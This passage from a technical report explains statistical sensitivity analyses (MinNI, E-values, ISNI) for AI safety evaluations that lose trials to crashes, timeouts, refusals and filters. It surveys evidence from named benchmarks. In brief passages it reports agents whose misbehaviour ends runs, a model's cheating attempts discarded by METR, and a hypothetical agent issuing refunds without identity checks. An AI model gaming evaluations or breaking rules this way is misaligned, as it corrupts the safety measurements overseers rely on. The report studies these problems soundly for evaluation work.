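### MinNI and unmeasured traits

Chen and Heitjan's index, MinNI (minimum nonignorability), assumes that failing and exclusion both depend on an unrecorded trait, whereas an odds ratio only measures how strongly the two are associated. Suppose the trait is whether a task is hazardous. Hazardous tasks fail more often and are more likely to trigger a refusal or a crash. Within each type of task, hazardous or ordinary, failing and exclusion are unrelated.

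Let ordinary tasks fail at a rate f₀ and hazardous tasks at a rate f₀ + a. Let h_E be the share of excluded trials with hazardous tasks, and h_S the share of scored trials. The failure rates of the two groups are then

$$\text{excluded: } f_0 + a\,h_E \qquad\qquad \text{scored: } f_0 + a\,h_S$$

Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of a(h_E − h_S). Write b for the difference in shares, h_E − h_S. By the bias identity, the bias is the gap times the share of trials excluded:

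$$\text{bias} = a \cdot b \cdot \frac{m}{N}$$

There is no bias if either difference is zero. This happens when a trait makes tasks harder but is equally common among excluded and scored trials, or when it causes crashes but doesn't affect how often trials fail.

For a given bias, many pairs of a and b have the right product. Chen and Heitjan pick the pair closest to zero, meaning the one with the smallest a² + b². This is always the pair in which a and b are equal, so the index is

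$$\text{MinNI} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{bias}}{m/N}}$$

They set the bias to one standard error, which gave a MinNI of 0.14 for the Edinburgh survey. For a safety claim, it makes more sense to set the bias to the distance between the reported rate and the threshold. With a 95% threshold, that distance is 3.04 percentage points. Dividing it by the 8% of trials excluded gives 0.38, and the square root gives a MinNI of 0.62. With a 98% threshold, the distance is only 0.04 points, and MinNI is 0.07.

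A MinNI of 0.62 means that hazardous tasks would have to both fail 62 percentage points more often than ordinary tasks and make up a share of the excluded trials that is 62 points higher than their share of the scored ones. Only 1.96% of the scored trials failed, so hazardous tasks can make up at most 3.2% of them (1.96/62), or about 15 trials. At that maximum, they would make up about 65% of the excluded trials, or 26 of the 40. About 9 of the 15 scored hazardous trials and 16 of the 26 excluded ones would fail, and every ordinary trial would pass. The harness would have lost nearly two-thirds of all the hazardous trials. An evaluator who knows the task set can probably tell whether that happened.

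A much smaller difference in failure rates would overturn the 98% claim. If hazardous tasks fail 8% of the time and other tasks fail 0.5% of the time, it would be enough for hazardous tasks to make up 20% of the scored trials and 27% of the excluded ones. A difference that small in the mix of tasks could easily go unnoticed.

### Ratios and the E-value

Chen and Heitjan also define MinNI with ratios. Suppose ordinary tasks pass R times as often as hazardous ones and are R times as common among scored trials as among excluded ones. The exact bias then depends on how common the trait is, which the data can't show, so they take the worst case. The smallest R that reaches the tipping point is

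$$R = \frac{1}{1-\sqrt{1 - \dfrac{q^*}{s/n}}}$$

This is 2.65 for a 95% threshold and 1.08 for 98%. In the worst case for 95%, all the scored trials are ordinary tasks, which pass 98% of the time, and 62% of the excluded trials are hazardous tasks, which pass 37% of the time.

This index resembles a measure used in epidemiology, where an unmeasured trait could explain an apparent effect. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied by working out how much more common such a gene would have to be among smokers to explain the link. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) cites a study in which smokers had 10.7 times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. By Cornfield's reasoning, the gene would have to be at least 10.7 times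 as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain that result.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a stricter condition that involves both associations. If each is equally strong, then to explain away an observed risk ratio RR, each must be at least

$$RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Epidemiologists now call this number the E-value. For a risk ratio of 10.7 it is about 21.

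The formula can be applied to missing trials by treating "being scored" as the exposure and "passing" as the outcome. In the running example, scored trials pass 98.04% of the time and excluded ones 60% at the tipping point, so the risk ratio is 1.63 and the E-value is 2.65. The E-value formula is algebraically the same as the ratio version of MinNI, but the interpretation is different. An E-value measures how much confounding would make a causal effect disappear, while MinNI measures how much would bring a pass rate down to a chosen threshold.

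The measure in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) is a better match for comparisons between two systems that both have excluded trials. It shows how much a study could distort the risk ratio between two groups by observing only a selected part of a population. The distortion depends on four associations, two in each group. If all four are equal, each must be at least √RR + √(RR − √RR) to explain the result, where RR is the observed risk ratio. In one of the paper's examples, a study linked the Zika virus to microcephaly, a birth defect, with an odds ratio of 73.1. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion, but each association would have to be 16.6 for this to explain the whole link. If one AI system appeared to fail three times as often as another, each association would have to be only 2.9.

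### What strength is plausible?

None of these indices measures whether the required association is realistic. Chen and Heitjan leave that to a "hypothetical expert". Ding and VanderWeele say their method is "without assumptions" only in that the inequality always holds. Claiming that the trait is too weak to satisfy the inequality is an assumption.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) gives no cut-offs for a large or small E-value, because what counts as large or small depends on the outcome and on what the researchers have already adjusted for. The paper recommends comparing an E-value with the associations of traits that the study measured.

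Task length can serve as such a yardstick in the timeout example. Long tasks failed 7.3 points more often than short ones, and their share of the excluded trials was 87 points higher than their share of the scored ones. The product of these differences is 0.064. Overturning the 95% claim takes a product of 0.38, so an unmeasured trait would need a product about six times that of length. Overturning the 98% claim takes only 0.005, and the product for length is already more than twelve times that. The comparison is most useful when the evaluator has recorded the traits most likely to matter. If the harness records length but not hazard, a small product for length is little evidence that the claim would hold.

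VanderWeele and Mathur also warn about selective reporting. In a survey of published E-values, 33 of 87 articles gave an E-value only for the main estimate, omitting the usually weaker one for the confidence interval. They suspect that researchers calculate E-values more often when the result is reassuring. An evaluator who can choose between an odds ratio of 33 and one of 7.3 has the same temptation to report only the larger one.

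### Trade-offs between the two associations

MinNI is a single point on a curve. For the 95% threshold, each of these pairs has the same effect on the pass rate:

| Hazardous tasks fail more often by | Their share of excluded trials is higher by |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 38 points |
| 80 points | 48 points |
| 62 points | 62 points |
| 50 points | 76 points |
| 40 points | 95 points |

The index of 0.62 is the minimum for only the larger of the two differences. Ding and VanderWeele showed in 2014 that, for a two-valued trait, both differences must be at least as large as the gap itself (38 points here), and the larger must be at least the square root of the gap (62 points). An evaluator who is sure that no trait changes the failure rate by more than 30 points can therefore rule out the whole curve.

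The top row describes what happens when failing itself causes exclusion, as when an agent's misbehaviour crashes its virtual machine. The "trait" is then that the trial was going to fail. It raises the failure rate by 100 points, so its share of the excluded trials needs to be only 38 points higher. For this kind of exclusion, 0.62 makes the claim look more robust than it is. Higgins and colleagues distinguish the same two routes in medicine, where data can be missing because of an unrecorded common cause or directly because of the outcome, and the tipping odds ratio covers both.

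Chen and Heitjan therefore also plot the full curve, which is more useful than the index if the evaluator knows one of the two associations. If one association is slightly weaker, the other may have to be much stronger. In an example from Ding and VanderWeele, two associations of 4.44 each would explain away an observed risk ratio of 2.5, but if one is only 3, the other has to be 10.

### Dependence on the scale

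The same evaluation gives very different numbers on different scales.

| Index | 95% threshold | 98% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MinNI, differences | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| MinNI, ratio of pass rates | 2.65 | 1.08 |
| MinNI, ratio of failure rates | 40 | 1.87 |
| Tipping odds ratio | 33 | 1.28 |

The 2.65 and the 40 come from the same formula and data, and differ only in whether the outcome is passing or failing. A reader might find 2.65 modest and 40 enormous.

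The three versions of MinNI can't be converted into one another, because the weakest trait that would overturn the pass rate is different for each. When MinNI uses differences, hazardous tasks fail about 62% of the time and make up 65% of the excluded trials. When it uses failure ratios, they fail 40% of the time, compared with 1% for ordinary tasks, and make up all of the excluded trials. Both traits lie on the curve in the previous table, and no statistical argument shows that one is more realistic than the other.

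Converting the tipping odds ratio into an E-value adds confusion. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, a tutorial on confounding, gives the usual shortcuts of using the odds ratio itself for rare outcomes and its square root for common ones. With these shortcuts, an odds ratio of 33 gives an E-value of 66 or 11, and neither is right here. The evaluator has both pass rates and should use them directly.

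Differences have their own problem because the index depends on how finely the trait is divided. If "hazardous" is split into two categories, such as biology and hacking, the 2014 bound falls from 0.62 to 0.44. Each category then needs to be only 44 points more common among the excluded trials, although together they are 87 points more common. Ding and VanderWeele note that ratios don't have this problem and that this may be a reason to prefer them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also says that this kind of analysis works best with risk ratios for binary outcomes.

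The choice of scale has affected conclusions in medicine too. Ding and VanderWeele discuss data in which smokers died of coronary artery disease 1.7 times as often as nonsmokers, and bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers. Bad temper might have explained smokers' higher death rate when measured by ratios, but it fell just short when measured by differences, at 0.012 points against the required 0.013. Ding and VanderWeele caution that sampling error could account for a gap that small.

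For a pass rate, the odds ratio works equally well with passes or failures, since swapping them only changes 33 to 1/33. But q* is easier to understand than any of the indices. Readers can understand "the claim fails if fewer than 60% of the excluded trials would have passed" without a scale or hypothetical trait, and an evaluator who can rerun some of those trials can check it directly.

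## Does the index of local sensitivity work for pass rates near 100%?

The index of local sensitivity to nonignorability (ISNI) measures how fast an estimate starts to move once exclusion depends on the outcome, whereas the tipping odds ratio starts from a changed conclusion. Troxel, Ma and Heitjan proposed it in *An Index of Local Sensitivity to Nonignorability* (2004) as a simple screening tool, because models with nonignorable missingness were complicated and took a lot of computation to fit. ISNI has free software and a rule of thumb for interpreting the result, but for pass rates near 100% that rule makes estimates look much more robust than they are.

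### The slope at zero

The index uses the selection model from the first section, in which the log odds of exclusion are γ₀ + γY. If γ = 0, exclusion doesn't depend on the outcome. At γ = −1, the odds of exclusion are *e* (about 2.7) times as high for a fail as for a pass.

The data can't reveal γ, but an analyst can pick a value, treat it as known, and estimate the pass rate under it. Repeating this for many values gives a curve of estimates against γ. If the curve is flat around γ = 0, a little nonignorability hardly matters, and if it is steep, the estimate is sensitive. ISNI is the slope of the curve at γ = 0, and it gives a straight-line approximation:

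$$\hat\theta(\gamma) \approx \hat\theta(0) + \text{ISNI}\times\gamma$$

The analyst can calculate this slope without fitting any nonignorable model. For a model with parameter θ, Jing derives

$$\text{ISNI} = \left[-\sum_{\text{scored}} \frac{\partial^2 \ln f_\theta(y_i)}{\partial\theta^2}\right]^{-1} \sum_{\text{excluded}} (1-h_i)\,\frac{\partial E_\theta(y_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

Here f is the probability of an outcome under the model, E is the expected outcome, and h is the chance that a trial is excluded, estimated from recorded facts alone. The first factor is the squared standard error of the ordinary estimate, and the second measures how strongly θ affects the missing outcomes.

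For a single pass rate, θ is just p. The squared standard error is p(1 − p)/n. The expected outcome of each trial is p, so its derivative is 1, and each trial has the same chance of being scored, n/N. The sum over the m excluded trials is then mn/N, and

$$\text{ISNI} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{mn}{N} = \frac{m}{N}\,p(1-p)$$

This has the same size but a minus sign in some papers, including Xie, Qian and Qu (2010), *A Semiparametric Approach for Analyzing Nonignorable Missing Data*, because they use G = 1 for an observed outcome.

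In the running example, ISNI is 8% of 0.0192, or 0.153 percentage points. Under ISNI's linear approximation, γ = −1 would lower the pass rate from 98.04% to 97.89%.

### The c statistic

To judge whether a slope is large, Troxel and colleagues compared it with the standard error:

$$c = \frac{SE}{|\text{ISNI}|} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{m}{N}\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here c is the size of γ at which the straight line gives a bias of one standard error. They suggested treating sensitivity as significant when c is below 1. Using this cutoff means assuming that an odds ratio of 2.7 (γ = 1) is common enough to worry about.

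Xie's software guide, *isni*, explains that c = 10 means the bias reaches one standard error only if a change of 0.1 in the outcome significantly changes the odds of exclusion. A pass-or-fail verdict can't change by 0.1, so c is easier to interpret if we take its exponential, which gives an odds ratio. A c of 10 gives an odds ratio of about 22,000, and a c of 0.1 gives 1.1.

Jing calls c "MinNI", and *Analysis of local sensitivity to nonignorability with missing outcomes and predictors* (Chen and Heitjan, 2022) uses that name for a more general version of c. Chen and Heitjan's 2023 index, which this report calls MinNI, measures the strength of an unmeasured trait. Jing's formula also multiplies c by the standard deviation of the outcome, which makes sense for counts and continuous measurements. Jing keeps binary outcomes on their natural scale, however, and Xie's guide likewise uses the plain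 ratio for them. Multiplying by the standard deviation in the running example would change c from 4.2 to 0.58 and reverse the verdict.

### The Edinburgh survey

Chen and Heitjan published c for the Edinburgh student survey, which lets us check the formula. In the survey, 37.6% of the answers were missing and 73.2% of the rest were positive, so the slope is 0.376 × 0.732 × 0.268, or 7.4 percentage points per unit of γ. Dividing the standard error of 0.72 points by this slope gives c = 0.097, which matches the published value.

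This is far below 1. If the odds of declining differed by a factor of only 1.1 between students who would have said yes and those who would have said no, the bias would be as large as the standard error. The straight line is also accurate here. Calculated exactly, the estimate falls by one standard error at γ = −0.095 and rises by one standard error at γ = 0.099.

MinNI leads to the same conclusion, since Chen and Heitjan consider both the 0.14 for differences and the corresponding 1.19 for ratios small. They also tried a trait that half the students share and that triples both the odds of a yes and the odds of answering. It would make the observed rate 2.2 points too high, or about three standard errors.

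Both indices depend on how much is missing, but c depends on it more strongly than MinNI does. If only 10% of the answers were missing and the standard error stayed the same, MinNI would roughly double, from 0.14 to 0.27, and c would almost quadruple, from 0.097 to 0.36. The trait that triples both odds would then cause a bias of 0.5 points, less than one standard error.

### A c of 4.2 for the running example

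In the running example, c is 4.2, more than forty times the survey's value. According to the rule, the pass rate is insensitive to nonignorable missingness. Yet two failures among the 40 excluded trials would bring it below 98%.

This is partly because c measures what it would take to move the estimate by one standard error, or 0.65 points, while the 98% threshold is only 0.043 points away. An evaluator can fix this by dividing the distance to the threshold by ISNI. This gives 0.28 for a 98% threshold, which correctly shows that the claim is fragile, and 19.8 for a 95% threshold.

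Near 100%, c also depends on little except the share of trials excluded and the number of recorded fails. The term np(1 − p) is then almost equal to the number of fails, so

$$c \approx \frac{N/m}{\sqrt{\text{number of scored fails}}}$$

With 9 fails and 8% of trials excluded, this is 12.5/3, or about 4.2. For c to fall below 1 with the same share excluded, the evaluator would need almost 160 recorded fails, which would take more than 8,000 scored trials at a 98% pass rate. Most safety evaluations with high pass rates and few exclusions will therefore count as insensitive, no matter how close their pass rates are to their thresholds.

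A low c doesn't necessarily mean a safety claim is fragile either. If the running example were 100 times larger, c would fall to 0.42, correctly indicating that bias could exceed the sampling error. But the tipping odds ratio for a 95% threshold would still be 33.

MinNI differs less between the two datasets. For a bias of one standard error, it is 0.28 in the running example, twice the survey's 0.14.

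### The exact curve

For a pass-or-fail outcome, there is no need to approximate the curve. Scharfstein (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Randomized Trials with Missing Data*, gives an exact formula for how γ changes the success rate among missing cases. In the notation used here, the pass rate among excluded trials is

$$q(\gamma) = \frac{p\,e^{\gamma}}{p\,e^{\gamma} + 1 - p}$$

and the full pass rate is (n/N)p + (m/N)q(γ), as in the bias identity. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, about an internet-based trial to help people stop smoking, repeats its analysis for nine values of γ from −4 to 4. Doing this for the running example shows how far the straight line departs from the curve:

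| γ | Odds ratio for failing, excluded against scored | Full pass rate, straight line | Full pass rate, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 98.20% | 98.14% |
| 0 | 1 | 98.04% | 98.04% |
| −1 | 2.7 | 97.89% | 97.79% |
| −2 | 7.4 | 97.74% | 97.17% |
| −3 | 20 | 97.58% | 95.91% |
| −4 | 55 | 97.43% | 94.03% |

At γ = 4, the straight line gives 98.66%, which is impossible because the rate would be only 98.2% even if every excluded trial passed.

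The slope of the exact curve is (m/N)q(1 − q), and ISNI is the slope at γ = 0, where q equals p. When p is 98%, p(1 − p) is only 0.019, so ISNI measures the slope where the curve is still fairly flat. As γ becomes more negative, q falls and q(1 − q) grows, reaching a maximum of 0.25 when half the excluded trials fail. The curve is then 13 times as steep as at γ = 0. In the Edinburgh survey, p(1 − p) is already 0.196, so the slope can't increase much.

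A straight line is the first step of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve by adding successive terms. Gao, Hedeker and colleagues (2016), in *A scalable approach to measuring the impact of nonignorable nonresponse*, developed nonlinear indices that go beyond this first step. Adding a quadratic term in the running example helps considerably, but not enough for the 95% threshold:

| Fall in the pass rate | Size of γ needed, straight line | With a quadratic term | Exact | Exact odds ratio |
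|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 98% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| By one standard error | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| To 95% | 19.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 33 |

Converting the straight-line values into odds ratios greatly magnifies the error. A γ of 4.2 gives an odds ratio of 67 instead of 5.6, and a γ of 19.8 gives about 410 million instead of 33. An evaluator who relied on the 410 million figure would dismiss a scenario in which 16 of the 40 excluded trials fail.

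The straight-line value has a better interpretation that involves no approximation. Call it L. A fall in the full pass rate fixes how far q must fall, and by the definition of ISNI that fall is p(1 − p)L. The failure rate among excluded trials is then

$$1 - q = (1-p)(1 + pL)$$

The excluded trials would therefore have to fail 1 + pL times as often as the scored ones. For c = 4.2 this is 5.1 times as often, which means a failure rate of 10% instead of 2%, or 4 of the 40 excluded trials. For the 95% threshold it is 20 times, as the previous section found. The error comes only from treating the index as a log odds ratio. By the formula above, the cut-off of c = 1 means that excluded trials fail about twice as often as scored ones.

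The straight line becomes more accurate as the pass rate moves away from 100%. With the same 460 scored and 40 excluded trials, but a pass rate of 90% among the scored trials, the straight line gives 1.9 as the size of γ needed to lower the estimate by one standard error, and the exact calculation gives 1.2. At a pass rate of 70%, the values are 1.3 and 1.1.

Success rates near zero cause the same problem in tests of dangerous capabilities. In the earlier example of hacking tasks with a 5% ceiling, c is 4.4, so the result counts as insensitive under the rule. The straight-line approximation gives γ = 6.3 to reach the ceiling, but the exact value is 2.2.

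### Adding task covariates

ISNI is more useful for analyses more complicated than a single proportion. The isni package for the statistical language R has a function, isniglm, for regression models. For a pass-or-fail outcome, it can fit a logistic regression that predicts the log odds of passing from recorded facts such as task length.

On the log-odds scale, the ISNI of a single pass rate is m/N, the share of trials excluded. The standard error changes by the same factor as the slope, so c stays at 4.2.

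For a comparison between two groups, ISNI is the difference in their missing shares. Xie's guide fits a regression to the Edinburgh survey, in which students of medicine, dentistry and veterinary science were less likely to report having had sex. The coefficient for these faculties is −0.73 and its ISNI is −0.17, so c is below 1 and the coefficient counts as sensitive. The −0.17 reflects the difference in nonresponse, which among men was 24% in the medical faculties and 41% in the others. The coefficient comparing men and women isn't sensitive by the same rule, because their nonresponse differed much less.

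This could badly mislead someone comparing two AI systems. The model assumes that γ is the same for both, so if each system lost 8% of its trials, the ISNI of the gap between them in log odds is zero and the comparison looks perfectly robust. But if misbehaviour caused one system's crashes and a power cut caused the other's, the lost trials could have very different failure rates. The tipping counts for rankings avoid this problem because they allow the excluded trials of the two systems to differ.

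Accounting for a recorded fact, such as task length, can also change c a lot. In the timeout example, every excluded trial was a long task, so the relevant p is the 91.7% pass rate of the scored long tasks. ISNI is then 8% of 0.917 × 0.083, or 0.61 points, and the standard error of the adjusted pass rate is 0.82 points. This lowers c from 4.2 to 1.3. The exact value of c is 0.92, so the straight-line approximation puts this case on the wrong side of the cut-off.

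Xie, Qian and Qu point out that a missing outcome gets more weight if its predicted chance of being observed was high. In an evaluation, an unexplained crash on a short task therefore gets more weight than a timeout on a long one. The model for exclusion also needs to be accurate. If the harness records length in minutes, for example, the log odds of a timeout may not rise linearly with length. Xie and colleagues fit a smooth curve instead, which reduced the bias from assuming the wrong shape in their simulations.

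### Repeated attempts and missing predictors

Attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. A mixed model allows for this by giving each task its own level of difficulty, and the package's isniglmmbin function computes ISNI for such models. The manual, *Index of Local Sensitivity to Nonignorability* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2021), describes the function's default, which is to predict whether an outcome is missing partly from whether the previous one was missing. That default suits studies of patients who visit a clinic repeatedly, and the manual's example is a study of people trying to quit smoking.

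Attempts that a harness runs in parallel have no meaningful order, so the default would depend on the file's sort order. An evaluator can instead supply the estimated chance that each attempt is scored. The function can also use more than one nonignorability parameter, which might help if crashes depend on the outcome more than refusals do.

A crashed trial can be missing predictors as well as its outcome. This happens, for example, if the harness saves the number of tool calls only at the end of a trial. Chen and Heitjan extended ISNI to missing predictors in 2022. Gao and colleagues found that when outcomes and predictors are missing together, the linear index can fail to detect the effect of nonignorability, while their nonlinear indices can detect it. An evaluator could avoid much of this problem by saving predictors as the trial runs.

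### Criticism of local methods

Scharfstein objects that local sensitivity analysis examines only a small neighbourhood of the standard assumption, and asks, "What if there are assumptions outside the local neighborhood which are plausible?" He prefers a global analysis, which makes the assumption steadily more extreme until the conclusion changes. The tipping count and tipping odds ratio apply this approach to a pass rate.

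Xie, Qian and Qu, developers of the method, warn that the approximation may be inaccurate when γ is large. They say ISNI works best for moderate nonignorability, for example when the analysis already includes many recorded predictors of missingness. Their simulations used continuous outcomes and only values of γ from −1 to 1, but the exact γ for the 95% threshold in the running example is −3.5.

Some users overlook this caveat. *Spectral quantitative and semi-quantitative EEG provide complementary information*, a study of childhood malnutrition and later cognitive decline, had missing brain recordings because of limited funding. It used isni and adopted the rule that c of at least 1 "demonstrates robust estimates". Troxel and colleagues originally offered c below 1 as a warning sign, and the absence of that sign doesn't show that an estimate is robust.

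Another criticism concerns local influence, a related method that gives each case its own small amount of nonignorability to find the cases that change the results most. Jansen, Hens and colleagues (2006), in *The nature of sensitivity in monotone missing not at random models*, showed that it tends to pick up many kinds of anomaly in the data, not only nonignorable missingness. The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* gives an example from a trial of the antidepressant fluvoxamine. The two most influential patients overall had severe side effects at both visits, so neither had a missing outcome at the second. Two other patients stood out for their influence on the model of side effects, but no longer did when the analysts used only age or only sex as a predictor.

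This criticism applies less to ISNI, which uses one γ for all cases. For a single pass rate, ISNI depends only on s, n and m, so an unusual trial can't distort it. For the same reason, ISNI doesn't reflect why trials were excluded, and c is 4.2 whether a power cut or the agent's misbehaviour caused the 40 exclusions. Unusual trials become a concern once an evaluator uses regression or looks at the influence of individual trials, because a task with an extreme length could then be mistaken for evidence about missingness.

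The result also depends on the shape of the model for exclusion. Jing shows how to replace the logistic curve with a probit curve, which is based on the normal distribution, and rescale c to make the two comparable. In the running example, this changes c from 4.2 to 3.8, which is a small change compared with the error from the straight line.

### Choosing between the index and the exact calculation

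For a single pass rate, evaluators should use the exact calculation. Troxel and colleagues approximated because the full models were hard to fit, but here the exact γ at the tipping point is minus the natural logarithm of the tipping odds ratio. The exact value matters most when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%, or when failing can itself cause exclusion, because γ may then be far from zero. If task categories explain some of the exclusions, evaluators can still get an exact answer by applying the formula for q(γ) within each category, as in the timeout example.

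ISNI is useful for screening a regression with many coefficients, especially one with continuous predictors or repeated attempts, because refitting the model for a range of γ would take much longer. It can show which estimates need a closer look, as long as pass rates are well away from 0% and 100% in the groups that lost trials. Near 100%, a c below 1 is still a valid warning that bias could exceed the sampling error, because the exact γ for a one-standard-error fall is even smaller. A c above 1 does not rule out such bias, so the evaluator should then calculate q* for the threshold that the claim depends on.

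## Can an evaluator find out how the excluded trials would have gone?

An evaluator can usually rerun the task from an excluded trial, whereas clinical researchers may never learn what happened to a patient who dropped out. The harness has often also kept a log of what the agent did before the trial ended. Reruns and logs can both provide evidence about q, the pass rate of the excluded trials. How good that evidence is depends mostly on why the trials are missing.

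### Infrastructure crashes

The share of trials lost to infrastructure faults varies widely. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a test of whether written instructions help agents, 78 of 9,396 trials (0.8%) ended without a score, nearly all because a shell command ran past its time limit. Buchanan and colleagues filtered out about 27% of trials when they analysed failures on Terminal-Bench, because of faults such as provider interruptions, failed logins and sandbox crashes. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure problems also meant that OpenAI never ran 23 of the 500 problems in one version of SWE-bench when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

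Lost trials also tend to cluster. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that manage changing workloads, lost 33 of 758 trials in its "heavy" tier but only 3 of 587 elsewhere. If heavy tasks are also harder, the lost trials would have failed more often than the rest, even if every crash was an accident.

The best evidence on how crashed trials would have gone comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources, and 5.8% of trials ended in infrastructure errors. The error rate fell to 2.1% with three times the resources and to 0.5% with no cap.

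Tripling the resources kept 3.7% of the trials from crashing, but the success rate didn't change significantly (p = 0.40). Anthropic concluded that most of the tasks that had been crashing "would have failed regardless", because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, since preventing crashes in 3.7% of trials can add at most 3.7 percentage points, but Anthropic says it also saw the pattern in its data.

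Dropping such crashes makes a capability score too high. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this errs on the side of caution, because the dropped trials would mostly have been failed attempts at something harmful. The finding is weak evidence about conduct tests, where an agent taking a wrong approach might be more likely to break a rule.

### Time and token limits

A trial that runs out of time usually leaves some work behind, which the evaluator can score. Buchanan and colleagues did this and found that 11.8% of the timed-out trials passed. Counting every timeout as a fail would have been slightly too harsh, while dropping them all would have meant assuming that they pass as often as other trials.

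A longer time limit can show how many of the rest would have succeeded. Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times the usual time. Few trials then timed out, except with the smallest models, so most of the remaining failures had some other cause. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since given every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach.

In a conduct test, extra time can also turn a pass into a fail by giving the agent more chances to break a rule. An evaluator who extends the time limit only for the excluded trials tests them under different conditions from the rest. If the longer limit is the right one, it should apply to every trial.

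### Refusals and provider filters

A refusal can look like a lack of ability. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a test of nine models on 71 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. One model refused in about 30% of its 710 attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it mostly entered through the tool for submitting answers. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model was able to solve those tasks, and concluded that its pass rate might have been much higher if it hadn't refused. Another model had a usage-policy flag in 31% of its transcripts.

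Rerunning a refused task may not help, because a refusal often depends on what the task asks for. In *DISCERN*, for example, Claude Fable 5 refused some task families outright. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals.

Provider filters create the same difficulty. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to speed up scientific programs. Safety classifiers for cybersecurity or biology stopped 3 of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs. Its score was 59.4% with those runs counted as zero and 65.6% without them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, so Opus 5.5 would have had to average about 85% on the three missing tasks to match it. Other agents' results on those tasks would help a reader judge whether that is likely. The provider could also switch off the filter for the evaluator, but that would change the quantity being estimated.

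### Unreadable answers and failed graders

When only the grader failed, the tested model's answer still exists, so the evaluator can recover the lost verdict by grading that answer again. A person can often read an answer that the harness couldn't parse.

Some trials leave no answer to read, as when DeepSeek's model used up its output allowance in *MANGO Arena*. The prompts were ordinary, and the evaluators thought a larger allowance was unlikely to fix the problem. In such cases, an evaluator can only call the model again or count the missing answer as an outcome.

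Regrading has its own risks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that never ran and a regrade that reconstructed the wrong environment, both of which "looked like ordinary results". The evaluator therefore needs to save the state of the environment at the end of each trial, and should also check some trials that already have a verdict. On one Terminal-Bench task, a broken build left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it passed wrong outputs. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired it, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

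### Runs that end because of the agent

An agent's own actions can end a run, and the excluded trials may then be the ones that matter most. The error message often doesn't show that the agent's actions caused the failure. Anthropic found that on one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages and, under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. The log records a memory error, but other models avoid it by choosing a leaner method.

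*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), a study of how agents explain faulty tools, left out 84 of 480 runs (17.5%), including 66 in which the agent hit a limit on repeated steps. The losses were heaviest when a tool returned an error code that the agent didn't recognise, because the Llama models tended to retry over and over. The GPT models lost no runs. According to the paper, the clustering of lost runs doesn't confound the comparison between models, because it is specific to some of them. That seems too generous, since the comparison is between all of the GPT runs and only those Llama runs in which the agent didn't get stuck.

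Dropping runs for misconduct can also remove most of the useful data. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts instead of counting them as failures, the 95% interval for the model's time horizon widened from 5–40 hours to 13–11,400 hours.

### What a log can establish

Published totals rarely show who or what ended a run. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, flagged 940 of its 84,600 attempts as probably having left no files. Dropping those attempts lowers the rate of safety failures by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the configuration. But every flagged attempt failed all the criteria, including the safety ones, so the drop follows from the scoring and isn't evidence of dangerous behaviour. Someone has to read the logs to tell faults of the agent from faults of the harness or infrastructure, because the filtered totals don't separate them.

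In a conduct test, a partial log can prove a fail but rarely a pass. If a customer-service agent had already issued a refund without checking the customer's identity when its container crashed, the trial is a fail whatever the agent would have done next. If it had broken no rule by then, the outcome is unknown. Reading all 40 logs in the running example would give a *minimum* number of fails and show how far each agent had got.

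Reading logs is fairly cheap. UK AISI paid about £30 to have a language model check 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. But the evaluator may have to act quickly because, according to UK AISI, Inspect keeps unlogged data for only three days after a crash.

Reviews of failed runs often find that the test was at fault. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined an airline customer service benchmark in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those 25 raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed all five times from 20.8% to 40.0%.

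However, a search for unfair failures can only raise the score. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it reviewed failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main result and called the review "a highly biased procedure" because it had covered only failures. An evaluator who reviews excluded trials to defend a high pass rate introduces the same bias unless they look equally hard for undeserved passes.

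### Predicting from other attempts at the same task

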